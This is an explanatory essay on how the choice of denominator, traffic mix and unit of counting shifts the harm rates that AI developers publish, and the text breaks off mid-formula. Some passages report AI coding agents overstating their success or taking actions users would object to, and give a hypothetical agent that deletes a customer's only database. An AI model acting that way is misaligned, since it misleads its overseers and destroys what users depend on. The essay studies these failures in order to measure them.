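# How denominators, traffic mix and units of counting change the safety rates of deployed AI systems

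## What goes into a safety rate

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding agents record what their systems do, and some publish how often the systems misbehave, usually as a rate, such as the number of harmful replies in every 100,000. For example, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document released with a family of models, OpenAI estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with its largest new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would violate the company's harassment policy. A turn is a single reply from the model.

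A safety rate is a fraction, so it can fall because the numerator shrinks or because the denominator grows. If people start using a chatbot for much more harmless work, such as fixing spreadsheets, the rate of harmful replies falls even though the model is the same and just as many people receive harmful replies. The rate also changes if the developer switches from counting messages to counting people. Anyone reading a published rate therefore needs to know what the developer counted and what it divided by.

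### From logs to a number

A safety rate can be calculated in the same way as a disease rate. *Lesson 1* of an epidemiology textbook by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets out the steps: decide what counts as a case, count the cases, divide by an appropriate denominator, then compare the result over time or between groups. For a chatbot, the case definition is a written policy on what makes a reply harmful. The cases are the replies that meet this definition, and they have to be found in the logs, the stored records of conversations.

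Nobody can read all the logs of a service with millions of users, so the developer takes a sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, giving every eligible message the same chance. A second language model, the grader, labels the reply to that message for a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. It labels that one reply and ignores any earlier ones in the conversation. The paper is mainly about forecasting, in which an unreleased model writes new replies to old conversations, but the team applies the same graders to real traffic after release. In both cases the last step is a division:

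rate per 100,000 = (replies labelled harmful ÷ replies sampled) × 100,000

If the grader flags 17 replies in a sample of 200,000, the rate is 8.5 per 100,000.

The smaller the sample, the more likely it is to miss rare behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, reports that its experiments were limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a random sample of a million.

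Sampling need not be even. At the image-sharing site Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, draw more heavily on posts that an automated score marks as risky, then correct for having done so. A post that was ten times as likely to enter the sample gets a tenth of the weight. The result still estimates the share for the whole site, and the team spends less of its labelling budget on harmless posts. Their rate is

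θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ ÷ Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of times people viewed post j that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the post violates the policy and 0 if it does not. Because the formula counts views, a violating post that nobody sees adds nothing, and one that a million people see adds a million. The logs also record where on the site each view took place, which lets the team work out a separate rate for each part of the site from the same sample.

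The developer first decides which traffic to include. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, conversations with file attachments, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex and the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. They say their rates best represent this filtered traffic, so the turns in "per 100,000 turns" come from far less than all use of OpenAI's models.

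A safety rate can also depend on whether the sample is drawn from conversations or from messages. The GPT-5.6 card describes sampling conversations with equal probability, while Williams and colleagues describe sampling messages. Sampling conversations gives a chat of three messages as much weight as a chat of three hundred, so the two methods would give different rates if harm is more common in long conversations. The difference may only be loose wording, since the card refers readers to the research paper for the details.

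Labels are imperfect, especially for rare harms. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content truly violates a policy, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless content produces about as many false detections as true ones. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of users' abuse of chatbots, the raw rate is 3.00% of user turns, but it drops to 0.90% after a correction for the detectors' precision. The choice of denominator is a separate problem and would distort comparisons just as much if every label were right.

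### The terms, with one chatbot as the example

The examples in this table all come from one week at an imaginary chatbot service. "Reply" means a message that the chatbot writes.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | The count of harmful or flagged events in a period | The chatbot gave 500 harmful replies this week. |
| Denominator | The total that the events are divided by | The chatbot gave 2,000,000 replies in all. |
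| Unit of analysis | The thing that is counted as harmful or not | The grader labels each reply, and does not label whole conversations or users. |
| Segment | A part of the traffic with its own kind of use | Programmers asking for help with code make up the coding segment. |
| Traffic mix | The share of all use that falls in each segment | Consumer chat accounts for 60% of replies, coding for 30% and enterprise customers for 10%. |
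| Overall rate | All harmful events divided by all traffic, segments pooled | 500 harmful replies in 2,000,000 is 25 per 100,000. |
| Segment rate | Harmful events in one segment divided by that segment's traffic | Consumer chat had 480 harmful replies in 1,200,000, or 40 per 100,000. |
| Conditional rate | Bad responses divided by risky situations only | Of 1,000 conversations about suicide, 30 contained an unsafe reply, or 3%. |

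The numerator depends heavily on how serious an event has to be before it counts. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had its new model redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' traffic, in a simulated workspace. A monitor flagged 34 tasks, or 0.063% of tasks, for misbehaviour at severity 3 or above, the level for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. For the previous model, it flagged 73 tasks, or 0.135%. Flags at severity 1 or 2, which cover things like overstating success, came to 13.62% of tasks for the new model. The new model's rate is therefore about one in 1,600 tasks if counting starts at severity 3, and about one in seven if it starts at severity 1.

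A conditional rate covers only one kind of conversation, so it is narrower than an overall rate and often more useful. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of responses falling short of the company's guidelines by 65% in challenging conversations about mental health. Those conversations are the denominator. Ten million extra requests for recipes would lower an overall rate but would not change this one. A conditional rate does not measure how often the risky conversations happen, and a model that handles each of them a little better may still do more harm in total if there are many more of them.

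Conditional rates are easy to confuse with scores on hard test sets. Developers build these sets from prompts on which earlier models did badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a disallowed response about 5% of the time on OpenAI's hard prompts about sexual content, but OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.07% for the same model and category in ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

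### Three rates and a count from one week

The imaginary service had 80,000 users in the week. They held 400,000 conversations and received 2,000,000 replies, of which 500 were harmful. The harmful replies occurred in 240 conversations and went to 180 users.

| Unit of analysis | Total in the week | Harmful, or containing harm | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 2,000,000 | 500 | 25 |
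| Conversation | 400,000 | 240 | 60 |
| User | 80,000 | 180 | 225 |

All three rates are correct and come from the same logs, but the highest is nine times the lowest. Counting users instead of replies makes the denominator 25 times smaller, because the average user received 25 replies that week. The numerator becomes less than three times smaller, because the average affected user received fewer than three harmful replies. The numerator shrinks more with greater clustering, which is the tendency of harmful events to fall on the same users or conversations.

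Each rate fits a different question. The chance that a random reply is harmful is one in 4,000. The chance that a conversation contains a harmful reply is about one in 1,700. A parent or a regulator may care more about the chance that a person who used the service that week met at least one harmful reply, which is about one in 440. A company that announces 25 per 100,000 and a critic who objects that it is really 225 don't disagree about the facts, because the company is counting replies and the critic is counting users.

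Published research varies in the same way. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of chatbot conversations from five platforms, reports that between 3.0% and 5.8% of conversations contain a toxic reply from the model, according to two detectors. Comparing that range with OpenAI's 8.6 per 100,000 turns would not show which chatbots are safer, because the units, definitions of harm and user populations all differ.

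The week's count of 500 harmful replies shows how much harm there was, which none of the rates can show. Public health agencies need both counts and rates. CDC gives planning as a use for counts, since an official ordering vaccine doses needs to know how many people will want one. Rates are for comparing populations of different sizes, or the same population at different times.

A fact sheet from North Carolina's health department, *Understanding Epidemiological Measures in Public Health Surveillance*, shows how counts and rates can rank places in opposite orders. In 2024, large, urban Wake County had 356 emergency visits for heat-related illness, and rural Martin County had 14. Wake needs more hospital beds for heat patients. But Wake has over 1.1 million residents and Martin about 22,000, so the rate was 3.1 per 10,000 people in Wake and 6.4 in Martin. A Martin resident was about twice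 as likely to visit an emergency department for heat-related illness.

The number of harmful replies a chatbot sends shows how much work awaits the people who deal with the consequences. It is a poor guide to whether the model has improved, because it doubles if the number of users doubles and nothing else changes. A rate corrects for this but can make a large amount of harm look small. At 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000, a service that produced a billion replies a day would produce 86,000 harassing ones a day, before any other safeguard blocked some of them. A list of reported incidents gives a count, which can't be turned into a rate without a record of how much the system was used.

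### Why a safety case needs a stable denominator

Developers use these rates to decide whether a model is fit to release. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI predicts that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. It calls the relative increase notable, but notes that the absolute rate is still low and concludes that the model "meets our safety bar". That judgement depends heavily on an overall rate.

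The formal version of such reasoning is called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. They criticise AI developers for treating the safety case as something to produce at launch. In older safety-critical industries, engineers start it early in development and keep it up to date until the system is retired.

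Keeping a safety case up to date requires measurements. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires "safety performance indicators" for this purpose. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that an indicator compares a metric with a threshold and is tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, but a claim can also be false while its indicator still passes.

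A chatbot's harm rate can fail in this way. Suppose the imaginary service's safety case includes the claim that harmful replies stay below 30 per 100,000. In the week above, the rate was 25, so the indicator passed. Some months later, programmers have started using the service, adding 1,000,000 coding replies a week, none of them harmful, to the old traffic of 2,000,000. The chatbot now gives 700 harmful replies a week, or about 23 per 100,000. The indicator passes by a wider margin than before, even though the chatbot gives 200 more harmful replies every week. Without the coding replies, the rate would be 35 per 100,000 and the indicator would fail.

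The narrow claim that the rate is below 30 is still true. But the rate was also meant to show that people are no more exposed to harm than when the developer judged the system acceptable, and it no longer does. The added coding traffic did not make consumer chat any safer. Pooled figures can mislead even more, because an overall rate can fall while the rate in every segment rises, an instance of Simpson's paradox.

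Ratiu and colleagues propose a second layer of monitoring for gaps of this sort, which would catch losses in the system as a whole when none of the lower-level indicators has tripped. A simple version for a chatbot would track the number of affected users alongside the rate. Another safeguard is to state the assumed traffic in the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that an AI safety case specify the deployment context its argument depends on and the conditions that call for reassessment, including changes in deployment scope. By that standard, a service that moves from mostly consumer chat to mostly coding should have its safety case reassessed even if its harm rate has never come near the threshold.

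## Theory: how a change in traffic moves the rate

An overall rate depends on how often the model misbehaves in each kind of use and on each kind's share of traffic. Suppose a chatbot service has two segments, chat and coding, and its developer labels every request. A request here is one user message and the model's reply. The figures below are invented, and the rates are per 100,000 requests.

| Segment | Month 1 requests | Harmful | Rate | Month 2 requests | Harmful | Rate |
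|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 800,000 | 400 | 50 | 900,000 | 540 | 60 |
| Coding | 200,000 | 4 | 2 | 2,100,000 | 63 | 3 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 404 | 40.4 | 3,000,000 | 603 | 20.1 |

Harmful replies became more common in both chat and coding, and their number rose from 404 to 603. Yet the overall rate fell by half, because coding, where they were less common, grew from 20% of requests to 70%.

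### The overall rate as a weighted average

The number of harmful events in a segment is its number of requests multiplied by its rate. Adding up the segments and dividing by all requests gives

R = Σ sₖrₖ

where R is the overall rate, sₖ is the share of requests that fall in segment k, and rₖ is the rate in that segment. In month 1 this is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 2 = 40.4. In month 2 it is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 3 = 20.1.

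The overall rate therefore always lies between the lowest and the highest segment rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) works out when a pooled figure can move in the opposite direction to its parts. If the shares stay the same and every segment rate rises, the overall rate must rise too. It must also rise, whatever happens to the shares, if the lowest segment rate in month 2 is above the highest in month 1. Neither condition holds here, because the shares changed a lot and month 2's lowest rate (3, for coding) is far below month 1's highest (50, for chat). With month 2's rates of 60 for chat and 3 for coding, the overall rate drops below 40.4 once coding makes up more than about 34% of requests.

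If the two months came in the opposite order, both segment rates would improve while the overall rate doubled. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case from baseball. Batters have struck out more often over the years because pitchers now throw more difficult pitches, even though batters have become better at hitting those and no worse at hitting easy ones. A chatbot can look worse for the same reason if its users start asking riskier questions.

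### Dilution

The simplest case is one in which the new traffic is entirely harmless. If N requests contain H harmful events, and B harmless requests arrive on top, the rate goes from

H ÷ N to H ÷ (N + B)

which is the old rate multiplied by N ÷ (N + B). Nothing about the model's behaviour enters this factor. Adding 2,000,000 harmless requests to month 1 would cut the rate from 40.4 to 13.5, and all 404 harmful events would still have happened. There is no floor either: with enough harmless traffic, the rate gets as close to zero as anyone likes.

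Dilution can also hide growth in harm. If the number of harmful events grows by a factor of g, the rate still falls as long as B, now the total growth in requests, is greater than (g − 1) × N. For example, if harmful events doubled from 404 to 808, the rate would fall when requests grew by more than 1,000,000.

New traffic lowers the overall rate whenever its own rate is below the existing one. In month 1 the existing rate was 40.4 per 100,000, so a new segment could have ten times the rate of coding and still lower the service's rate.

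### Splitting the change into a rate part and a mix part

Demographers met this problem long before chatbots existed. A town full of retired people has a higher death rate than a town full of students, even if people of any given age are equally healthy in both. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to divide the difference between two rates into a part due to the groups' own rates and a part due to their composition. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, write her method out in modern notation. For two months, it is

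R₂ − R₁ = Σ ½(s₁ + s₂)(r₂ − r₁) + Σ ½(r₁ + r₂)(s₂ − s₁)

with the sums running over the segments. The left-hand sum is the rate part: each segment's change in rate, weighted by its average share. The right-hand sum is the mix part: each segment's change in share, weighted by its average rate. Multiplying out the brackets leaves s₂r₂ − s₁r₁ for each segment, so the two parts add up exactly.

| Segment | Average share | Change in rate | Rate part | Average rate | Change in share | Mix part |
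|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.55 | +10 | +5.50 | 55 | −0.5 | −27.50 |
| Coding | 0.45 | +1 | +0.45 | 2.5 | +0.5 | +1.25 |
| Total | | | +5.95 | | | −26.25 |

The total is 5.95 − 26.25 = −20.3, which is the fall from 40.4 to 20.1. The changes in segment rates alone would have raised the overall rate by about 6 points, but the shift towards coding lowered it by about 26.

The mix part makes sense only as a total across coding and chat, because coding can gain share only if chat loses it. The +1.25 for coding does not by itself mean that the growth of coding raised the overall rate.

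Kitagawa's method averages the two months' shares, but a developer could use either month's shares instead. The rate part is +8.2 with month 1's shares and +3.7 with month 2's, and Kitagawa's average falls halfway between. She also devised a three-part version. With month 1 as the base, it gives a rate part of +8.2, a mix part of −24.0 and an interaction of −4.5, which arises because the shares and the rates changed together. A developer can change the size of the rate part by about a factor of two by choosing a different version, but not its sign in this example.

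Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only group proportions and rates, not individual records, which helps when privacy prevents sharing the underlying data. An AI company could let outsiders check the calculation by publishing each segment's share of traffic and its rate, without releasing any conversations.

### The fixed-mix rate

A fixed-mix rate answers a hypothetical question: what would the overall rate have been if the traffic mix had not changed? On month 1's shares, month 2's rate becomes

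0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 3 = 48.6

compared with 40.4 in month 1, a rise of about 20%. Public health agencies do the same with age groups when they compare death rates between places, and call the result a directly standardised rate.

The level of a fixed-mix rate means little by itself, because it depends on the mix the analyst chooses. With month 2's shares, the rate rises from 16.4 to 20.1, or about 23%. The starting figure is less than half as high, but the relative change is nearly the same. Whatever mix the analyst chooses, the increase must be between 20%, the rise in chat, and 50%, the rise in coding.

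That guarantee of direction no longer holds when some segments improve and others worsen. Suppose coding had improved from 8 to 3 while chat worsened from 50 to 60. The overall rate would rise from 41.6 to 48.6 using month 1's traffic shares, but fall slightly, from 20.6 to 20.1, using month 2's. A developer who chose the mix after seeing both results could report either a rise or a fall.

The same comparison can be made with counts. If month 1's segment rates had applied to month 2's traffic, there would have been 450 harmful chat replies and 42 harmful coding replies, or 492 in all, but the actual total was 603. Month 2 had 199 more harmful replies than month 1, of which 88 came from growth in use and 111 from higher rates.

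### Simpson's paradox and the Berkeley admissions

The kind of reversal in the example is called Simpson's paradox, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl traces its history in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013). Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899, Udny Yule in 1903 and Edward Simpson in 1951 described associations that disappear, rather than change direction, when groups are pooled or split. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel noted a reversal in a 1934 logic textbook, and Colin Blyth first called it a paradox in 1972.

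Simpson's example was a medical treatment. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients recovered, compared with 4 of 7 untreated ones. Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients recovered, compared with 2 of 5 untreated ones. The treatment looks slightly better for both sexes. But in the pooled table, 20 of 40 treated patients and 6 of 12 untreated ones recovered, which is half of each group. Most of the treated patients were women, who recovered less often with or without the treatment.

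A comparison between two groups can reverse completely when their subgroups are combined, as it did for Canadian family sizes from the 1970s, which the demographer Nathan Keyfitz studied. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97), but fewer in Canada as a whole (1.85 against 1.95). The order reversed because families in both language groups were smaller in Quebec, where 85.3% of French-speaking families lived, compared with 6.1% of English-speaking ones.

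The most famous case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. About 44% of the 8,442 men who applied got in, compared with about 35% of the 4,321 women. An associate dean feared a lawsuit, and officials asked the statistician Peter Bickel to look into the figures. The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) could find no such lawsuit, although many textbooks say the university was sued.

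In their 1975 analysis in *Science*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell looked for bias department by department because each department made its own decisions. Of 85 departments, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a University of Pennsylvania teaching page, gives the data for the six largest departments, to which 2,691 men and 1,835 women applied.

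| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Share of men's applications | Share of women's applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 31% | 6% |
| B | 63% | 68% | 21% | 1% |
| C | 37% | 34% | 12% | 32% |
| D | 33% | 35% | 15% | 20% |
| E | 28% | 24% | 7% | 21% |
| F | 6% | 7% | 14% | 19% |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Men's 15-point lead in the pooled figures does not appear in any department. Men did slightly better in C and E, however, so this is not a complete Simpson's paradox.

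The University of Pennsylvania page then calculates what amounts to a fixed-mix rate. For both sexes, it weights each department by its total number of applicants, men and women together. The admission rate becomes 39% for men and 43% for women.

The choice of mix also affects the result in the Berkeley data. Weighting departments by the number of men who applied gives admission rates of about 45% for men and 51% for women, while both rates are about 30% when the women's applications are used instead. Women's advantage ranges from nothing to nearly 7 points, mostly because of department A, which admitted 82% of its female applicants but had only 108 of them. The 15-point gap in men's favour disappears under all three sets of weights.

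### Why arithmetic cannot pick the right figure

The split figures are not always the right ones to use. Simpson's paper also contained an example with a pack of playing cards, in which he thought the combined table gave the sensible answer. According to Pearl, the choice between split and combined figures depends on what caused what, and the numbers don't contain this information.

Pearl compares two medical studies that could produce identical tables. In one, sex affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. The pooled table mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of sex, so the doctor should use the table split by sex. In the other study, patients are grouped by high or low blood pressure, measured after treatment, and the drug works partly by changing blood pressure. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would remove some of the drug's effect, so the doctor should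 use the pooled table. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, also argues that statistical criteria alone cannot settle which table to use in observational research generally.

Pearl's general rule, the back-door criterion, sets two conditions for measuring the effect of X on Y by splitting the data on Z. In a diagram of causes, Z must not be a result of X, and splitting on Z must block every path that links X and Y through something that influences X. Sex meets both conditions in the first medical study, but blood pressure does not in the second.

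For the chatbot, X is the change of model, Y is a harmful reply, and Z is the segment. Suppose the developer released a new model in month 2, the same month that a large contract with a software company began. The programmers would have arrived whichever model was running, so their arrival is not part of the model's effect. The analyst should remove its influence by using the segment rates or a fixed-mix rate, which show that the new model is worse.

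Suppose instead that the programmers came because the new model writes much better code. The release then did lower the chance that a random request ends in a harmful reply. The overall rate includes this effect, but the fixed-mix rate leaves it out. The logs could look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing why the programmers came, perhaps from sales records or by giving the new model to a random half of users.

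Even in this second story, the overall rate describes only the average request, so it doesn't show that the new model handles a given request more safely. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses the same complication in the Berkeley admissions case. An applicant's sex may influence the choice of department, which makes department a link in the causal chain, and the usual advice would be not to split on it. But a charge of discrimination concerns the direct effect of sex on the admission decision, so splitting by department is right. Similarly, whether a model has become more careful is a question about the model's direct effect on the reply, while how the release changed the service's rate is a question about the total effect.

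Pearl also gives a theorem about when a reversal should be impossible. An action that makes an event more likely in every group must make it more likely overall, "provided that the action does not change the distribution of the subpopulations". A new model that gives harmful replies more often in both chat and coding must therefore raise the overall rate if it does not change the traffic mix. The assumption is reasonable when the action is giving a drug and the groups are men and women, because the drug does not change a patient's sex. It is much less safe for a commercial AI model, since companies release new models partly to attract new uses.

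Kitagawa's decomposition can't fill this gap. *Decomposing mental health inequities* (2026) applies a regression-based extension of it to differences between ethnic groups and between men and women in the UK. The paper notes that the method makes no assumption about causal order, unlike mediation analysis, which tries to trace effects through intermediate steps. The decomposition gives the mix part of −26.25 exactly, but it can't establish whether the developer deserves any credit for it.

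Some philosophers reject Pearl's account of why Simpson's paradox surprises people. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia reviews, point out that the paradox is just as surprising when no causes are involved. For example, big marbles can have a higher proportion of reds than small ones in each of two bags, but a lower proportion once both bags are poured into one box. In their survey, only 12% of university students gave the right answer to the abstract version. This is a good objection to Pearl's explanation of the surprise, but it doesn't undermine his practical advice, because asking what effect a new model had is a causal question, which the marble example doesn't address.

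### Where fixed-mix rates fail

A fixed-mix rate controls only for the segments the analyst has defined. If the chat segment contains both everyday questions and companion chat, in which people treat the chatbot as a friend, the rate can still move when the mix of the two changes.

| Segment | Month 1 requests | Harmful | Rate | Month 2 requests | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 600,000 | 60 | 10 | 500,000 | 40 | 8 |
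| Companion chat | 200,000 | 340 | 170 | 400,000 | 500 | 125 |
| Coding | 200,000 | 4 | 2 | 2,100,000 | 63 | 3 |

The totals for chat are still 400 and 540, but the rate fell in both kinds of chat. Chat as a whole looked worse only because companion chat, the riskier kind, doubled. The fixed-mix rate on month 1's shares rose by 20% with two segments but falls by about 25%, from 40.4 to 30.4, with three, and both calculations are correct.

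Splitting the data more finely doesn't guarantee a conclusion closer to the truth. In *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, Dai and Wang (2025) prove that for any number of factors, one can construct data in which the conclusion reverses each time another factor is added. In their example, treatment 1 beats treatment 0 overall by 80% to 60%. It loses in both groups after a first split, wins in all four after a second, and loses in all eight after a third.

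Reversals are probably uncommon, at least in random data. Simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, put the probability below 3%. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful how far this figure applies to real data, which researchers can group in many ways. AI traffic seems to me to justify that doubt, because its segments can differ in risk by a factor of 25 or more and can grow at very different speeds.

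The boundaries between segments can also move. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, but fell within every group of students with the same high school grades. The pooled average showed the trend correctly. The group averages fell because high schools had become more generous with grades. The best B students became A students, which lowered the average of both groups.

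The same thing would happen if a developer changed the software that sorts requests into segments. If the new version moved 100,000 chat requests, 10 of them harmful, into coding in month 1 of the example, the chat rate would rise from 50 to 55.7 and the coding rate from 2 to 4.7. The fixed-mix rate would rise by about 13%, although every reply would be the same as before. The overall rate would stay at 40.4.

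Rates in small segments are noisy. Coding had only 4 harmful events in month 1. StatsDirect's *Standardize and Compare Two Rates*, part of a statistics program's manual, gives a formula for the range of true rates compatible with such a count if events occur independently. For 4 events, the 95% range is about 1.1 to 10.2 events, or 0.5 to 5.1 per 100,000, so the apparent rise in the coding rate from 2 to 3 could easily be chance. The rise in chat from 50 to 60 is much harder to dismiss as chance because it rests on hundreds of events.

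Sampling makes this worse. If the developer labelled a random 200,000 of month 1's requests instead of all of them, about 40,000 would be coding requests, which would produce 0.8 harmful replies on average. Nearly half of such samples would contain none. A developer who splits its traffic into fifty segments will have many rates of zero and a few alarming ones that each rest on a single harmful reply.

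A fixed-mix comparison can't cover a segment that didn't exist in month 1. Suppose the developer launches an agent in month 2 that can send emails and spend money, and it misbehaves often. If the comparison uses month 1's shares, the agent has a weight of zero, so the fixed-mix rate leaves it out. If it uses month 2's shares, the calculation needs a month 1 rate for the agent, which doesn't exist. The developer therefore has to report the new segment separately.

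A fixed-mix rate is still an average, so it can improve while one segment gets worse. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found something similar with a fixed set of questions, where traffic mix could not affect the result. They trained three small language models to show less gender bias, then tested them on questions about nine characteristics, such as age and religion. Half of the questions gave too little information to answer, so the right response was to say so. With all the questions pooled, accuracy improved for most characteristics, but on the questions with too little information, accuracy about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models.

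The hardest problem is that a new model can change how people use it. In the table with three segments, companion chat doubled, and harmful replies in that segment rose from 340 to 500. If companion chat grew because the new model was warmer and people enjoyed talking to it, then the release drew more people into the riskiest kind of use. The fixed-mix rate of 30.4 would reflect the better replies but leave out that extra exposure. People may also ask a more capable model harder or more dangerous questions within a segment, and labels such as "chat" or "coding" won't show the difference. Running both models on the same old conversations keeps the requests identical, so it can't detect how users respond to the new model.

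### When the overall rate is the right one

The overall rate is the right figure for measuring how often harm occurs in the service's actual traffic. A team that reviews a random sample of requests needs it to predict how many harmful ones it will find. In month 2, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 20 harmful requests, but a team using the fixed-mix rate of 48.6 per 100,000 would expect more than twice as many.

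The overall rate is also the better figure when the change in mix is itself the safety measure. Suppose the developer stops offering chat to children, which removes half of month 1's chat requests, and the rate among the remaining chat requests is still 50. Harmful events fall from 404 to 204 a month and the overall rate falls from 40.4 to 34, although the model itself is no better. The fixed-mix rate stays at 40.4, so it doesn't show this reduction in harm.

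## Theory: how the unit of counting changes the rate

A safety rate can also change while the traffic mix stays the same, because heavier use and repeated harm to the same person affect counts of messages, conversations and users differently.

### The units

The table's last column gives, for each unit, a change in use that would lower the rate without reducing harm. "Message" here means a reply from the model.

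| Unit | What one unit is | What can lower the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A word or piece of a word that the model writes | The model writes longer replies |
| Message | One reply | People ask for the same help in more, smaller requests |
| Conversation | All the messages in one chat | People start new chats more often |
| User per week | A person who used the service that week | Many light users join |
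| User per year | A person who used the service that year | Many people try it once and leave |
| Agent action | One step, such as editing a file | The agent works in smaller steps |
| Agent task | A whole job, from request to result | People split their work into more jobs |

Messages differ in size between products. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared people who typed to ChatGPT with people who spoke to it. It measured use in minutes because someone typing may put many questions into one message, while someone speaking asks them one at a time. If both receive the same bad advice once, the speaker has a lower rate of bad advice per message because the speaker sent more messages.

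In a trial with 981 participants, Phang and colleagues ran automated detectors for emotional cues on each message and counted a conversation if any message triggered one. They note that this can produce more false positives in long conversations. If errors are independent between messages, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of messages will flag about 1% of harmless conversations with 10 messages, but about 18% of those with 200. For ordinary ChatGPT traffic, they ran the detector on each conversation as a whole. A companion paper on the same trial reports results by message rather than by conversation.

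### One destructive step among 200

The unit of counting matters most for agents (AI systems that use tools to take actions) because a single request can lead to hundreds of steps. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a paper on detecting risky agent behaviour, defines a run as the user's request followed by a series of steps, each made up of an action and what the agent observes afterwards. It counts a run as unsafe if any step is unsafe.

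Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to tidy a company's files, and one of them deletes the only copy of a customer database. The failure rate is 0.5% per action but 100% per task, since there was only one task. If the next version of the agent takes 400 smaller actions and deletes the same database, the rate per action falls to 0.25%, but the company loses just as much.

The action rate is still useful to engineers. *AgentDoG2* also judges each action before its outcome is known, as a monitor must to block the action in time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends reporting both violations by step, to show which tools trigger them, and the share of runs with at least one violation. It recommends this because agents on long tasks can look safe on average and still have rare, catastrophic failures.

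Often no single action is to blame for an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes. They mention an agent that made a user's computer unusable by changing the system. An analyst could count one harmful action there or several, depending on where they think the damage began, but wouldn't have to decide this if they counted tasks instead.

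Sometimes a developer can't count tasks at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, made by customers' agents. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic had no reliable way to link these calls into sessions, so it could not calculate the share of tasks that included an irreversible step. If every task took 50 calls, that share could be anywhere from 0.8%, if every call in the affected tasks was irreversible, to 40%, if no task had more than one irreversible call. Most irreversible actions are presumably harmless, but the same uncertainty would apply to a count of harmful ones. Anthropic also notes that sampling by tool call over-represents deployments that take many steps.

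None of these counts reflects how bad the harm was. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separately measures how often tasks contain a violation and, among the tasks that do, how severe the violations are.

### A message rate that falls while the user rate rises

A chatbot's rate of harmful replies per message can fall while the share of users who receive one rises. Suppose a service has 100,000 users in each of two months, and no user receives more than one harmful reply in a month.

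| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages per user | 10 | 40 |
| Messages | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Users who receive a harmful reply | 100 | 200 |
| Message rate | 10 per 100,000 | 5 per 100,000 |
| User rate | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The message rate halved from month 1 to month 2, while the user rate doubled. Month 2 would have had 400 harmful replies at month 1's message rate, but it had 200. The lower rate could reflect a better model, or it could equally reflect an unchanged model whose users added mostly harmless requests. Twice as many people received a harmful reply in either case.

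A simple identity connects the two rates. Let H be the number of harmful messages, M all messages, A the number of affected users and U all users. Then

(H ÷ M) ÷ (A ÷ U) = (H ÷ A) ÷ (M ÷ U)
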